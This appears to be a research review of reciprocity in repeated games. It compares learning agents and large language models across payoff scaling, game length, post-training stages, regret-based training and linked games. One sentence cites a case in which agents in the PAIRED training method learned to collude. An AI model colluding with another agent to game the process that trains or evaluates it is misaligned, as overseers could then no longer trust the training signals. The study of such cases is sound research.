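| One selfish game | defection | cooperation |
| Selfish games with new values of b and c each episode | not known | not known |
| One game with randomly shared rewards | reciprocity, given enough uncertainty | not known |

Baker's result in the bottom row could come from varied rewards or varied partners, because both varied. The middle row separates the causes better, since new values of b and c change the reward for each move while every partner remains a selfish learner. If agents in the middle row defect when they train only with other learners but cooperate in the mixed pool, varied partners explain the cooperation. If they cooperate in both cases, varied rewards alone can produce cooperation.

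The researchers should run every combination a second time and tell agents about their partners before each game. In the mixed pool, they would tell an agent either the probabilities of its partner's random strategy or that its partner is another learner. With random sharing, they would tell it both players' reward weights. After training, all the networks should play the same selfish game without this information, against partners that return cooperation and partners that never do. If reciprocity disappears in the networks that were told about their partners during training, then agents learn to reciprocate because they have to work out what kind of partner they have, and random rewards are just one way to make that necessary.

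## Does learned cooperation carry over to new payoffs, games and wording?

Nearly all the learners described so far were tested in the games they had trained on, so their reciprocity may not extend beyond those games. Large language models allow a wider test because they can play any game that can be described in a prompt. Their cooperative habits come from human writing and from post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

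### Two tests of a general rule

An invariance test changes something that does not affect the strategic problem, such as the units of the payoffs, the names of the moves or the language of the instructions. A player with a general rule should behave as before. A sensitivity test changes something strategically relevant, such as the partner's conduct or the chance of another round, to see whether the player responds.

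In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.9, writing the payoffs as 300 and 100 leaves the threshold for cooperation at one third. Cutting the continuation probability to 0.2 puts it below that threshold, so defection becomes the better reply to tit-for-tat. Both a player who calculates and a habitual reciprocator should ignore the new units. In the shorter game, the calculating player should start defecting, while the reciprocator will go on returning cooperation, though it must still respond to what its partner does.

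An agent that values reciprocity in itself needed a bonus of more than 0.4 points for each returned cooperation to keep cooperating in the short game. If all payoffs are 100 times larger, the bonus has to exceed 40. An agent whose bonus stays the same may therefore cooperate less as the stakes rise, even though it still values reciprocity.

### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applied the invariance test to five commercial models. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which players try to keep their penalties low. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten different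 factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

The table shows the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest of these ranges. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where the penalties were fractions. A fixed bonus for reciprocity could explain why Qwen cooperated slightly less as the stakes rose, but not why Grok and GPT defected much more when the penalties were tiny.

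Han and colleagues also told each model either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when told they were selfish, Qwen by at least 68 percentage points on average. All five models did this at the two smallest scales.

The researchers did not establish why, but a model would produce the same pattern if it mistook the penalties for points. The cooperative option would then seem to earn 10 instead of 6 if the partner defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates, so a selfish player would pick it. A cooperative player would pick the other option, because two players who choose it would seem to earn 6 each instead of 2. The misread game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with the two moves swapped. The Chinese and Arabic prompts encouraged this mistake by listing penalties and then telling players to maximise a reward. But four of the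 five models were most sensitive to scale in English, so faulty wording in those two languages cannot be the main cause of the scale effect.

The models showed little sign of following a clean reciprocal rule at any scale. Play in most games did not exactly match always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. In 95 per cent of the games that Han and colleagues labelled as tit-for-tat, play matched none of the four strategies exactly, and tit-for-tat was only the closest fit. A model's next move also generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

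### Changing the length of the game

In a sensitivity test, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*) put language models into evolutionary tournaments with ten classic strategies, using Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Under these payoffs, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns at least as much as always defecting if that chance is at most one half. Always cooperating is the best reply only if the chance is at most one third, because above that, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. The first two columns of totals below ignore the experiment's cap of 30 rounds.

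| Chance of ending | Cooperator's total against tit-for-tat | Defector's total | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini responded much as a calculating player would. In the shortest games, its copies grew from 2 to 16 in a population of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out. GPT-4o mini did not start to defect, which matters more than its apparent rise in cooperation. That rise may mean very little, because about three quarters of all moves are opening moves when matches average 1.3 rounds, so the figure mostly measures how often the model opened by cooperating.

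Payne and Alloui-Cros's argument that the varied endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers of little use is only partly convincing. The literature on the prisoner's dilemma contains advice to play tit-for-tat and advice to defect when the game is likely to end soon, and a model could recall either. The moves were also labelled C and D, which may have made the game easier to recognise. Gemini's cooperation collapsed somewhere between a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of ending, so a rough sense that very short games call for defection would have been enough to produce the result. Games with a 30 or 40 per cent chance of ending, on either side of the one-third threshold, would be more informative. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once.

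A tournament against 240 classic strategies provides weaker evidence. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models did as well as the best classic strategies or better. But the paper does not name the models, and its prompt told them that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma. It also counts the matches each model won, which is a poor measure of success because tit-for-tat came first in Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring a single partner. The paper contradicts itself on whether models adapt faster or slower than people, and that comparison used ten people.

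### Reciprocity across developers and generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The newest included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each trial labeled the moves with one of six pairs of neutral letters, and the prompt listed them in random order, so a preference for a particular letter is unlikely to have produced the results.

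The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination rates, for example, all fell between 62 and 85 per cent. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation.

This range somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the models did not all face the same partners. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played each other, and how often a reciprocator cooperates depends on its partner. A fairer comparison uses the chances that a model cooperates after its partner cooperates (p) and after its partner defects (q). Both are calculated across all of the study's cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds.

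| Model | p | q | r = p − q | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 0.88 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 4.1% | 0.88 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 2.8% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 0.4% | 0.62 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% | 0.01 | under 3% |

The two Claude models and the two Gemini models clearly reciprocate, but they differ in the last round, which the prompt announced. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Defecting only in the last round is the best reply to tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 32 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

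The Claude models gave up that gain more than half the time. They may be more willing to cooperate in the last round than the table suggests. If 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine and Opus 4.6 kept to its usual p and q in round ten, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time, so its defections in that round could be ordinary retaliation. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may not reason backwards from the end.

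Both groups rarely forgive. Elif Akata and colleagues had already described unforgiving play by GPT-4, now an old model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites their work among the evidence that trust is hard to restore after a defection, for both language models and people. However, Affonso's figures combine partners that defect once with partners that always defect, and forgiving a partner that always defects would be pointless. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with mostly language-model players, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, often returned to cooperation after a partner had exploited it.

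Cooperation carried over to some games more than others. In games of trust, GPT-5 Nano also scored close to zero, and the Claude models scored high. But models that cooperated a lot did not consistently demand less when bargaining over how to divide something. This is easier to explain if the models have learned to return cooperation where a game offers a clear cooperative move than if they have a general concern for their partners' payoffs.

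Cooperation also did not reliably carry over from one generation of models to the next. It fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are therefore a poor guide to later models. The rates for the frontier models are also imprecise, because each model played only one trial per game and partner.

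### What post-training changes

Comparing models from different developers can't show which stage of training matters, but *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared stages within seven families of small open models. Each family had a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, with 84 combinations of payoffs and group sizes. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round.

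One game was a three-player donation game, in which a player who pays c gives b to each of the other two. If all three stop giving as soon as anyone stops, cooperation can last when the continuation probability is at least c/(2b). In the tests, 2b/c ranged from 2.4 down to 1.1, so this threshold ranged from 0.42 to 0.91. The continuation probability was 0.99, so calculating players could sustain cooperation in every version. When models were given the last forty rounds, the base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs, and the most fully trained models only 9 to 12 per cent.

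The trained models responded more to changes in payoffs than the base models did. In a public goods game, halving each player's return from a contribution, from 0.8 to 0.4 of a unit, lowered contributions from 42 to 31 per cent in the most fully trained models, but only from 60 to 57 per cent in the base models. The base models may have cooperated more just because they were choosing almost at random.

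In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the past moves the same and changed only whether models were told that this was the last round or that another round was 99 per cent likely. In the last round of a donation game, giving can only lower a player's own total. The models gave 61 per cent of the time in the last round and 64 per cent when another round was likely. Contributions in the public goods game hardly changed either, but in a game about sharing a common resource, models showed more restraint when another round was likely (59 per cent) than in the last round (44 per cent).

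These models mostly do not make the calculation that Gemini 3 Pro seems to make. Showing them the record of earlier play lowered their public goods contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, even when they had been told it was the last round. A player calculating only its own payoff would ignore that record, so this looks more like a habit of responding to past behaviour. The evidence is weak, though, because the effect varied widely between model families and hiding the record also made the prompt shorter.

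Another result suggests that the learned habit is not tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat needs only the last round, so showing a model forty past rounds instead of two should make no difference. Across six games, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the models fine-tuned on examples, and 11 in the most fully trained models. Liu and colleagues suggest that withdrawal after a defection leads to more withdrawal when neither player readily resumes cooperating. But in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the larger GPT-OSS-120B earned the same total in the prisoner's dilemma whether it could see one past round or 80.

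### Renamed moves and new partners

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites work by Lorè and Heydari in which the story around a game influenced models' strategic decisions. Researchers therefore often hide the game's name, but this only works if they also vary the new labels.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called cooperation "blue" and defection "yellow". They had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with changing partners. In the human experiment they used for comparison, cooperation was 56 per cent with fixed partners and 29 per cent with changing ones, as we would expect from reciprocators. None of the models showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one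 (28 per cent).

The models seem to fail the sensitivity test, but the study can't rule out a preference for one label. Blue was always the cooperative move, and the prompt listed it first, so a model that always picked the first colour would appear to cooperate every time. Swapping the colours in half of the games would have revealed such a preference. The study also ran only one trial per model and condition.

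Models can keep cooperating with new partners if the setting favours it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), which also measured cooperation with new partners, found that models cooperated more under both repeated interaction and competition between groups than under either alone.

### Training on one game and testing on another

The most direct test of whether cooperation carries over is to teach it in one game and look for it in others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning with explicit moral rewards to fine-tune a language model in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, against either a tit-for-tat program or another model in training. Some rewards depended on the model's actions, reflecting ethical duties, and others on the consequences for both players. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to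 several other games with two players and two moves.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to prove that the model had generalised. The objection is reasonable because cooperating always raises the players' total in a donation game, so a model that has learned to choose the cooperative move will behave the same way in these games as one that has learned to maximise the total.

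Two games from the beginning of this report would distinguish them. In snowdrift with T = 6, two cooperators earn 6 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn 7. In the stag hunt, hunting stag adds nothing if the other player hunts hare. The pair would earn 3 points in total, compared with 6 if both hunted hare.

| Game | Partner's move | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
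|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Snowdrift, T = 6 | cooperate | 6 | 7 |
| Stag hunt | defect | 3 | 6 |

A model that has learned to maximize the pair's total payoff should defect in the last two rows. If it cooperates in all three, it has probably learned to cooperate regardless of the payoffs. A rule never to defect against someone who has just cooperated would produce a third pattern, because it requires cooperation in the snowdrift game even though the pair would earn less.

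*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained agents on examples instead of rewards. It fine-tuned one agent on choices that follow from a purely selfish utility, and another on choices from a utility with a moral component. After fairly little training, the two agents behaved differently from each other and from GPT-4o across three game protocols. But both sometimes chose actions that were not the best given their stated beliefs about the other player, which suggests that they had learned typical choices more thoroughly than the utility that generated them.

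*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to tasks much less similar to the training games. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on numerical games, with no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments on unrelated subjects. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only when the model had trained on iterated public goods games. This is encouraging evidence that training on games can teach a model something general, though a model can do less harm without returning cooperation or forgiving defections.

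Further training can also remove cooperation, as Piche and colleagues found when models became greedy after training against copies of themselves.

### Separating a rule from its rivals

When a language model responds to cooperation by cooperating, it may be following a general rule, recalling what people write about a famous game, reacting to labels, or calculating which choice gives the best payoff in that case. The table shows the change in behaviour that each explanation predicts under four controls.

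| Explanation | Moves renamed and swapped | New story and payoffs, same threshold | Game too short for cooperation to pay | Length hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | no change | no change | still returns cooperation | no change |
| Recall of a famous game | no change if the payoffs are familiar | reciprocity weakens | defects in the familiar version | no planned last-round defection |
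| Labels | changes | changes | no change | no change |
| Calculation | no change | no change | defects | no planned last-round defection |

The existing studies each used some of these controls, and no single explanation fits all their results. Scaling the payoffs should have no effect on a model that follows a rule based only on moves, or one that calculates only from relative payoffs. Scaling did affect the five models that Han and colleagues tested, so they do neither consistently. Affonso randomised the labels, so labels are a poor explanation for the reciprocity of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a model could easily recognise payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gemini defected in the last round, which is consistent with calculation or recall. Claude cooperated in that round, which is consistent with a general rule or a failure to think ahead.

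A better experiment would tell the model exactly how its partner plays. Suppose the prompt describes two clinics that can send each other supplies, and each time one does, the sender loses 7.4 and the receiver gains 14.8. The experimenter also tells the model that the other clinic always copies the model's previous move, and what that clinic did in the first round. If the model sends supplies now, it loses 7.4 and gets back 14.8 if there is another round, so sending increases its own expected total when the chance of another round is above one half. This is true whatever the other clinic did first, but a reciprocator would base its choice on that first move.

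| Partner's first move | Chance of another round | Calculation | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| sent supplies | 60% | send | send |
| kept them | 60% | send | keep |
| sent supplies | 40% | keep | send |
| kept them | 40% | keep | keep |

The explanations predict different choices in the two middle rows. A generous reciprocator would sometimes send supplies in the second row, but less often than in the first. Researchers should repeat the test with swapped labels, scaled payoffs and several other stories, and with the familiar prisoner's dilemma. In a separate conversation, they should ask the model which choice would earn more, to check that it can do the arithmetic.

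If a model answers that question correctly and still follows its partner's first move in every version, it has a general rule of reciprocity. If it follows the partner only in the familiar version, it is probably recalling the literature. If its choices depend on the chance of another round and switch when that chance is 50 per cent, it is calculating. The switch should then move to 70 per cent when the cost rises to 70 per cent of the benefit.

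## What a robust rule costs in a single game

An agent that returns cooperation in every game gives up reward in games where defecting would have earned more. Such a rule is usually defended as robust, which means little until we know how to weigh a loss in one game against a gain in another.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Three measures describe how well a rule does across a set of situations, each consisting of a game and a partner. Its average payoff is the mean of what it earns in each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. Its worst-case payoff is the least it earns in any situation. Its maximum regret is the largest gap, in any situation, between its payoff and that of the best strategy for that situation.

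These criteria can disagree even in a very small set. The table shows total payoffs in three donation games with c = 1.

| Game | b | Expected rounds | Tit-for-tat, against tit-for-tat | Always-defect, against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, against always-defect | Always-defect, against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 20 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

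Always-defect has the better worst case because it never earns less than 0, while tit-for-tat can lose a point. But tit-for-tat has a much lower maximum regret, because it never falls more than 1 point short, while always-defect forgoes 17 points in game A when the partner reciprocates.

If the three games are equally common, tit-for-tat earns more on average as long as at least 17 per cent of partners reciprocate. If every partner reciprocates and games B and C are equally common, it earns more as long as game A makes up at least about 4 per cent of games.

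The 17 points do not affect the worst-case criterion. No player can earn more than 0 against an unconditional defector, so that partner sets the worst case regardless of the results with other partners.

The size of tit-for-tat's advantage also depends on the units. Measured per round, always-defect's regret in game A is 1.7 and tit-for-tat's largest regret is still 1, so the gap is much smaller. Nowak expresses the payoffs in each game as a share of the range between the lowest and highest average that players can reach. This gives every game equal weight, regardless of the size of its payoffs.

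### Training on worst cases or on regret

Reinforcement learning researchers can build these criteria into training by having a second process, often called a teacher, choose the situations. If the teacher always chooses the situation in the table that gives the learner its lowest payoff, it will keep presenting defectors. The learner will then learn to defect without finding out what it could earn from a reciprocator in game A.

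By contrast, a teacher that selects games for high regret presents game A with a tit-for-tat partner when the learner always defects. Once the learner reciprocates, the teacher switches to defectors or the one-round game. If the learner can choose only between the table's two strategies, it minimizes its maximum regret by playing tit-for-tat in 17 of every 18 episodes, which lowers that regret from 1 to about 0.94.

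*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this kind of training as a game in which the learner minimises the largest regret that the teacher can find. If the two reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the learner can solve every solvable environment. But regret depends on the best possible payoff, which is rarely known outside simple games. PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates regret by comparing two learners, while a third agent designs environments that are easy for one and hard for the other. *AI Finds A Way* lists PAIRED as a case of unexpected behaviour because the agents learned to collude.

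For reciprocity, the teacher has to choose the game and the partner together, because always-defect has regret only when the game is long and the partner reciprocates. It has none in game A against a defector, and none in games B and C against tit-for-tat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MAESTRO that selects such pairs, and proves that at equilibrium it also minimises the largest regret.

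*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compared the criteria in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The agents could train with copies of themselves and with nine simple partners, including tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table gives total payoffs with these training partners.

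| Training | Average payoff | Worst-case payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| On regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| On an even mix of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Only with copies of itself | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |
| None (random play) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

Each of the first three methods did best on its own criterion. The agent trained on the worst case mostly defected. Two copies that always defect earn 3 each instead of 12, which would account for the agent's regret of 9. It had trained almost entirely against a pure defector and had not learned how to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could do equally well in the worst case with much lower regret.

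The agent trained on an even mix learned a rule close to cooperating until its partner defected. Doing well on average therefore favoured reciprocity here, but not generosity. This is weak evidence about selfish agents, though, because copies shared rewards equally and so had no reason to exploit each other.

The ranking changed when Villin and colleagues tested the agents with 512 random variations on the training partners. The agent trained on the worst case now had the highest average, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the agent trained on the even mix and 7.96 for the one trained on regret. It also kept the best worst case and a regret of 9. An agent with the best average among familiar partners may therefore lose that lead when the partners change slightly.

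Villin and colleagues also prove limits on how much worse an agent's worst case can get with new partners that resemble the old ones. The limit grows with the square of the game's length. In this test it allows a fall of 11.25 points, which is little reassurance when totals range only from 0 to 15.

Worst-case training doesn't always produce defectors. Villin and colleagues tested it in a cooking game where both players gain equally from every soup they deliver, and found that it gave better average and worst-case results than regret training. With one set of unfamiliar partners, even its maximum regret was lower (118, against 187 for regret training). Regret training may have done worse because it needed an estimate of the best possible score with each partner, which is hard to get in a complex game. Also, because the rewards are shared, neither cook can profit at the other's expense.

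### How much a shared rule can forgive

In a game that goes on indefinitely, the limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. An agent that forgives this much has a degree of reciprocity of one third. If it plays the same way in a game with b = 1.5, its reciprocity is too low, because it would have to be two thirds for cooperation to be the better choice for its partner. The partner earns 0.5 per round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. If the partner always defects, the forgiving agent loses two thirds of a point per round.

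Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, show that players who treat their games separately must keep forgiveness within the limit in every game where they want to sustain cooperation. A player using a single rule for b = 3 and b = 1.5 can therefore forgive at most one third of defections, which is the limit in the harder game, b = 1.5.

In the easier game, this stricter rule recovers more slowly from mistakes. Each accidental defection leads to an average of 2 retaliatory defections instead of 0.5. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two players using the stricter rule cooperate 97.1 per cent of the time instead of 98.5 per cent, so each scores about 0.03 points less per round.

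A stricter rule earns slightly less in the easier game but avoids exploitation in the harder one. If partners in the harder game learn to do whatever earns them the most, an agent earns about 0.5 per round with forgiveness just under one third and loses about 0.7 with forgiveness of two thirds. The stricter rule earns more overall once the harder game makes up more than about 2 to 3 per cent of rounds.

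The limit on forgiveness is even lower in short games. When b = 1.5, a continuation probability of 0.9 lowers it from 33 to 26 per cent. In game B, which lasts two rounds on average, even tit-for-tat does not make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner, so no level of forgiveness is safe.

A learner can correct excessive generosity if it keeps learning. When average forgiveness neared the limit in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, a few of the most forgiving learners began to reciprocate less. The others responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters went back to full reciprocity. An agent that applies a fixed rule across games cannot make this correction.

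### When experiences with different partners mix

These calculations assume that an agent remembers each partner separately. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when it doesn't. Each player plays a separate repeated donation game with each neighbour. On each move, the player has a probability γ of acting on its latest experience with anyone instead of its experience with the current partner. This could be confusion or a deliberate habit of passing on the treatment the player has just received.

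Reiter and colleagues placed one unconditional defector among 24 tit-for-tat players on a grid, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5. Without crosstalk, a defector can harm only its own partners, but with it, players who had met the defector began to defect against others, who passed the defection on until cooperation disappeared. When the 24 players forgave one third of defections instead, only those near the defector lost much.

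Crosstalk makes forgiveness more necessary, but it also reduces how much a population can afford. A player who meets a defector may act on its memory of a cooperator, so the defector receives cooperation that it would not otherwise get. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, a defector receives cooperation in a share γ + (1 − γ)q of rounds, and cooperators still earn more if:

q < 1 − c/((1 − γ)b)

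The chance of remembering the right partner, 1 − γ, affects the limit in the same way as the continuation probability did earlier. If players use the wrong memory for a quarter of their moves, the limit falls from 67 to 56 per cent when b = 3, and from 33 to 11 per cent when b = 1.5. A rule that has to cover both games can therefore be only slightly generous.

The number of partners also matters. In groups of 16 with b = 3 and forgiveness of one third, Reiter and colleagues found that cooperators outearned a lone defector for γ up to 0.85 when each player had two neighbours in a ring, but only up to 0.41 when everyone met everyone. With fewer partners, a player's latest experience is more likely to have been with the current partner.

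Without crosstalk, cooperators in this model get their largest lead over the defector by never forgiving. As crosstalk increases, the best level of forgiveness first rises, because forgiveness stops defection from spreading. It then falls, because the spread becomes too hard to stop and cooperators do better by refusing to cooperate with the defector. All the games in the model have the same payoffs, so it shows the effect of mixing up partners but not of mixing up different kinds of game.

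### Several games with the same partner

Two people often deal with each other in several ways at once, and each can respond in one game to what happened in another. Donahue and colleagues call such games linked, and found that linking them relaxes the limit on generosity. With reactive strategies, the total benefits a defecting partner can expect to lose across all the games only have to match the costs it saved.

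Suppose the two games have b = 3 and b = 1.5, with c = 1 in each. A partner who defects in both saves 2 and puts benefits of 4.5 at risk. An agent can therefore forgive up to about 56 per cent of these double defections, compared with 33 per cent when it applies one rule to each game separately. A partner who defects in only one game saves 1, so the agent can keep cooperating in both games after up to about 78 per cent of such defections.

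Donahue and colleagues simulated populations of 50 that played games with b = 5 and b = 3 at the same time. Players who could not link their games cooperated 74 per cent of the time in the more valuable game and 38 per cent in the other. When they could link them, these rates rose to 87 and 64 per cent. Successful players became less cooperative in both games after a defection in either. With linking, cooperative equilibria also survived more than 18,000 mutants on average, compared with about 1,000 without it.

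Linking also helps players who remember their own moves. Win-stay, lose-shift needs b to be at least 2c in every game, so it fails when b = 1.5. A linked strategy that cooperates in all games only if the players' last moves matched in each one needs total benefits to be at least twice total costs. The two games with b = 3 and b = 1.5 meet that condition, since their benefits total 4.5 and twice their total costs is 4.

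These gains occur only in social dilemmas where players need repetition to cooperate. Donahue and colleagues found that linking the games can slightly reduce cooperation when one of them is a coordination game, where players may cooperate even without repetition.

People don't seem to get the predicted benefit. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025), 316 students played for at least 20 rounds. A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 4 in the high-benefit game and 3 in the low-benefit game.

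| Participants played | Cooperation in the high-benefit game | Cooperation in the low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Both games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Both games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Chance might explain one of the low-benefit differences, but the overall pattern contradicts the prediction that playing two games with one partner helps. Participants with one partner did link the two games. In the high-benefit game, they cooperated 90.5 per cent of the time after the partner had cooperated in both games, but 64.8 per cent after the partner had cooperated only in the high-benefit game. With different partners, the low-benefit game hardly mattered (85.8 and 84.2 per cent).

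Retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation was already lower in the first round. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may treat playing two games at once as a different kind of task. In their model, the advantage of linking the games can disappear if habits spill over from one game to the other, or if people adjust their play in one game without considering its effects on the other.

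### When recognising the game is worth its cost

An agent that can't tell its games apart has to use one rule for all of them. Many agents could find out more with some effort, but telling games apart is less valuable to an agent that already has a good general rule. Suppose an agent meets only reciprocators, and games A, B and C are equally common. Tit-for-tat averages 7.67 points, and choosing the better strategy for each game averages 8.17, so recognising the game adds half a point. An agent that would otherwise always defect averages only 2.5, so recognising the game adds 5.67 points.

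Whatever the mix of situations, knowing both the game and the partner can't raise a rule's average score by more than the rule's maximum regret, which is 1 point for tit-for-tat in these games. An agent that has to give up more than that to learn both should keep to the rule, provided its partners don't react to what it knows.

An agent that tries to recognise which game it is playing, but does so unreliably, can do worse than one that doesn't try, even when recognition takes no effort. This is because a mistake in game A loses far more than a correct judgement in game B or C gains. When the three games are equally common and every kind of mistake is equally likely, acting on its judgement helps the agent only if that judgement is wrong less than about 8 per cent of the time.

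Whether it is worth recognising the game also depends on how long the relationship lasts. An agent that recognises the easier of two games can forgive two thirds of defections in that game instead of one third, and gains about 0.03 points per round. If it loses 1 point by working out which game it is in, it needs about 35 rounds to recover that point.

Recognizing the game is worth much more when games call for different patterns of play, and forgiveness cannot make up for using the wrong pattern. Over ten rounds, two players each lose 5 points if they cooperate steadily instead of taking turns in the snowdrift game with T = 6, and 10 points if they take turns instead of cooperating steadily in the donation game with b = 3.

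Information can also change how a whole population behaves. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that knew which of two games they were in with populations that did not. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 1.8 in the richer game and 1.3 in the poorer one. In one example, any defection in the richer game moved the players to the poorer game for one round.

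Uninformed players could sustain cooperation only with ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, which resumes cooperating after one round of mutual defection. A player who defected gained 1 point at once and lost 0.8 in the round of mutual defection that followed, so defection brought a net gain and soon dominated. Informed players evolved a version that also defected in the next round of the richer game. This longer punishment deterred defection, and cooperation lasted.

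A small rule change reversed the effect of information, so that informed populations cooperated less. When players could leave the poorer game only if at least one of them cooperated, ordinary win-stay, lose-shift was enough to deter defection. In informed populations, strategies that differed from win-stay, lose-shift only in some situations could spread by chance, and defectors could then invade.

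Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 games of this type in which the players' moves fully determine the next game. Information made no difference in 21 of them and raised cooperation in most of the rest. Only two games ever showed a sizeable advantage for uninformed players. However, players in the model gave up no payoff to get information, and the study compared populations in which everyone had it with populations in which nobody did. The results therefore don't show whether a single player would gain enough from information that its partners lack to justify giving up some payoff for it.

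## Is a learned rule of reciprocity a preference?

An agent that gives up half a point to return cooperation in the short game with δ = 0.2 may do so from habit or because it values returning cooperation. Economists and philosophers have tried to tell such motives apart in people and have asked whether a self-interested agent would choose to be a reciprocator.

### Sen's rankings of rankings

Economic models usually give each person a single ranking of the available options. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that this ranking has to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual choices all at once. He distinguished two reasons for helping others. Sympathy means that another person's welfare affects one's own. Commitment means choosing an option despite believing that another would leave one better off.

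Sen describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and on hearing that it was the small one, replies that the first has nothing to complain about. The first boy has indeed lost nothing if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, but his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment.

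The Bayesian Reciprocator acts from something like sympathy, since a trusted partner's payoff adds to its own utility. An agent would show commitment if it cooperated even when its whole utility, including any concern for its partner, favoured defecting. Sen's broader definition of commitment also covers a choice that is best for the person, if they would still have made it in some situation where it wasn't. This is hard to check in people, who often don't know what they would have done in other circumstances, but easier in a trained agent, because researchers can change the payoffs and run it again.

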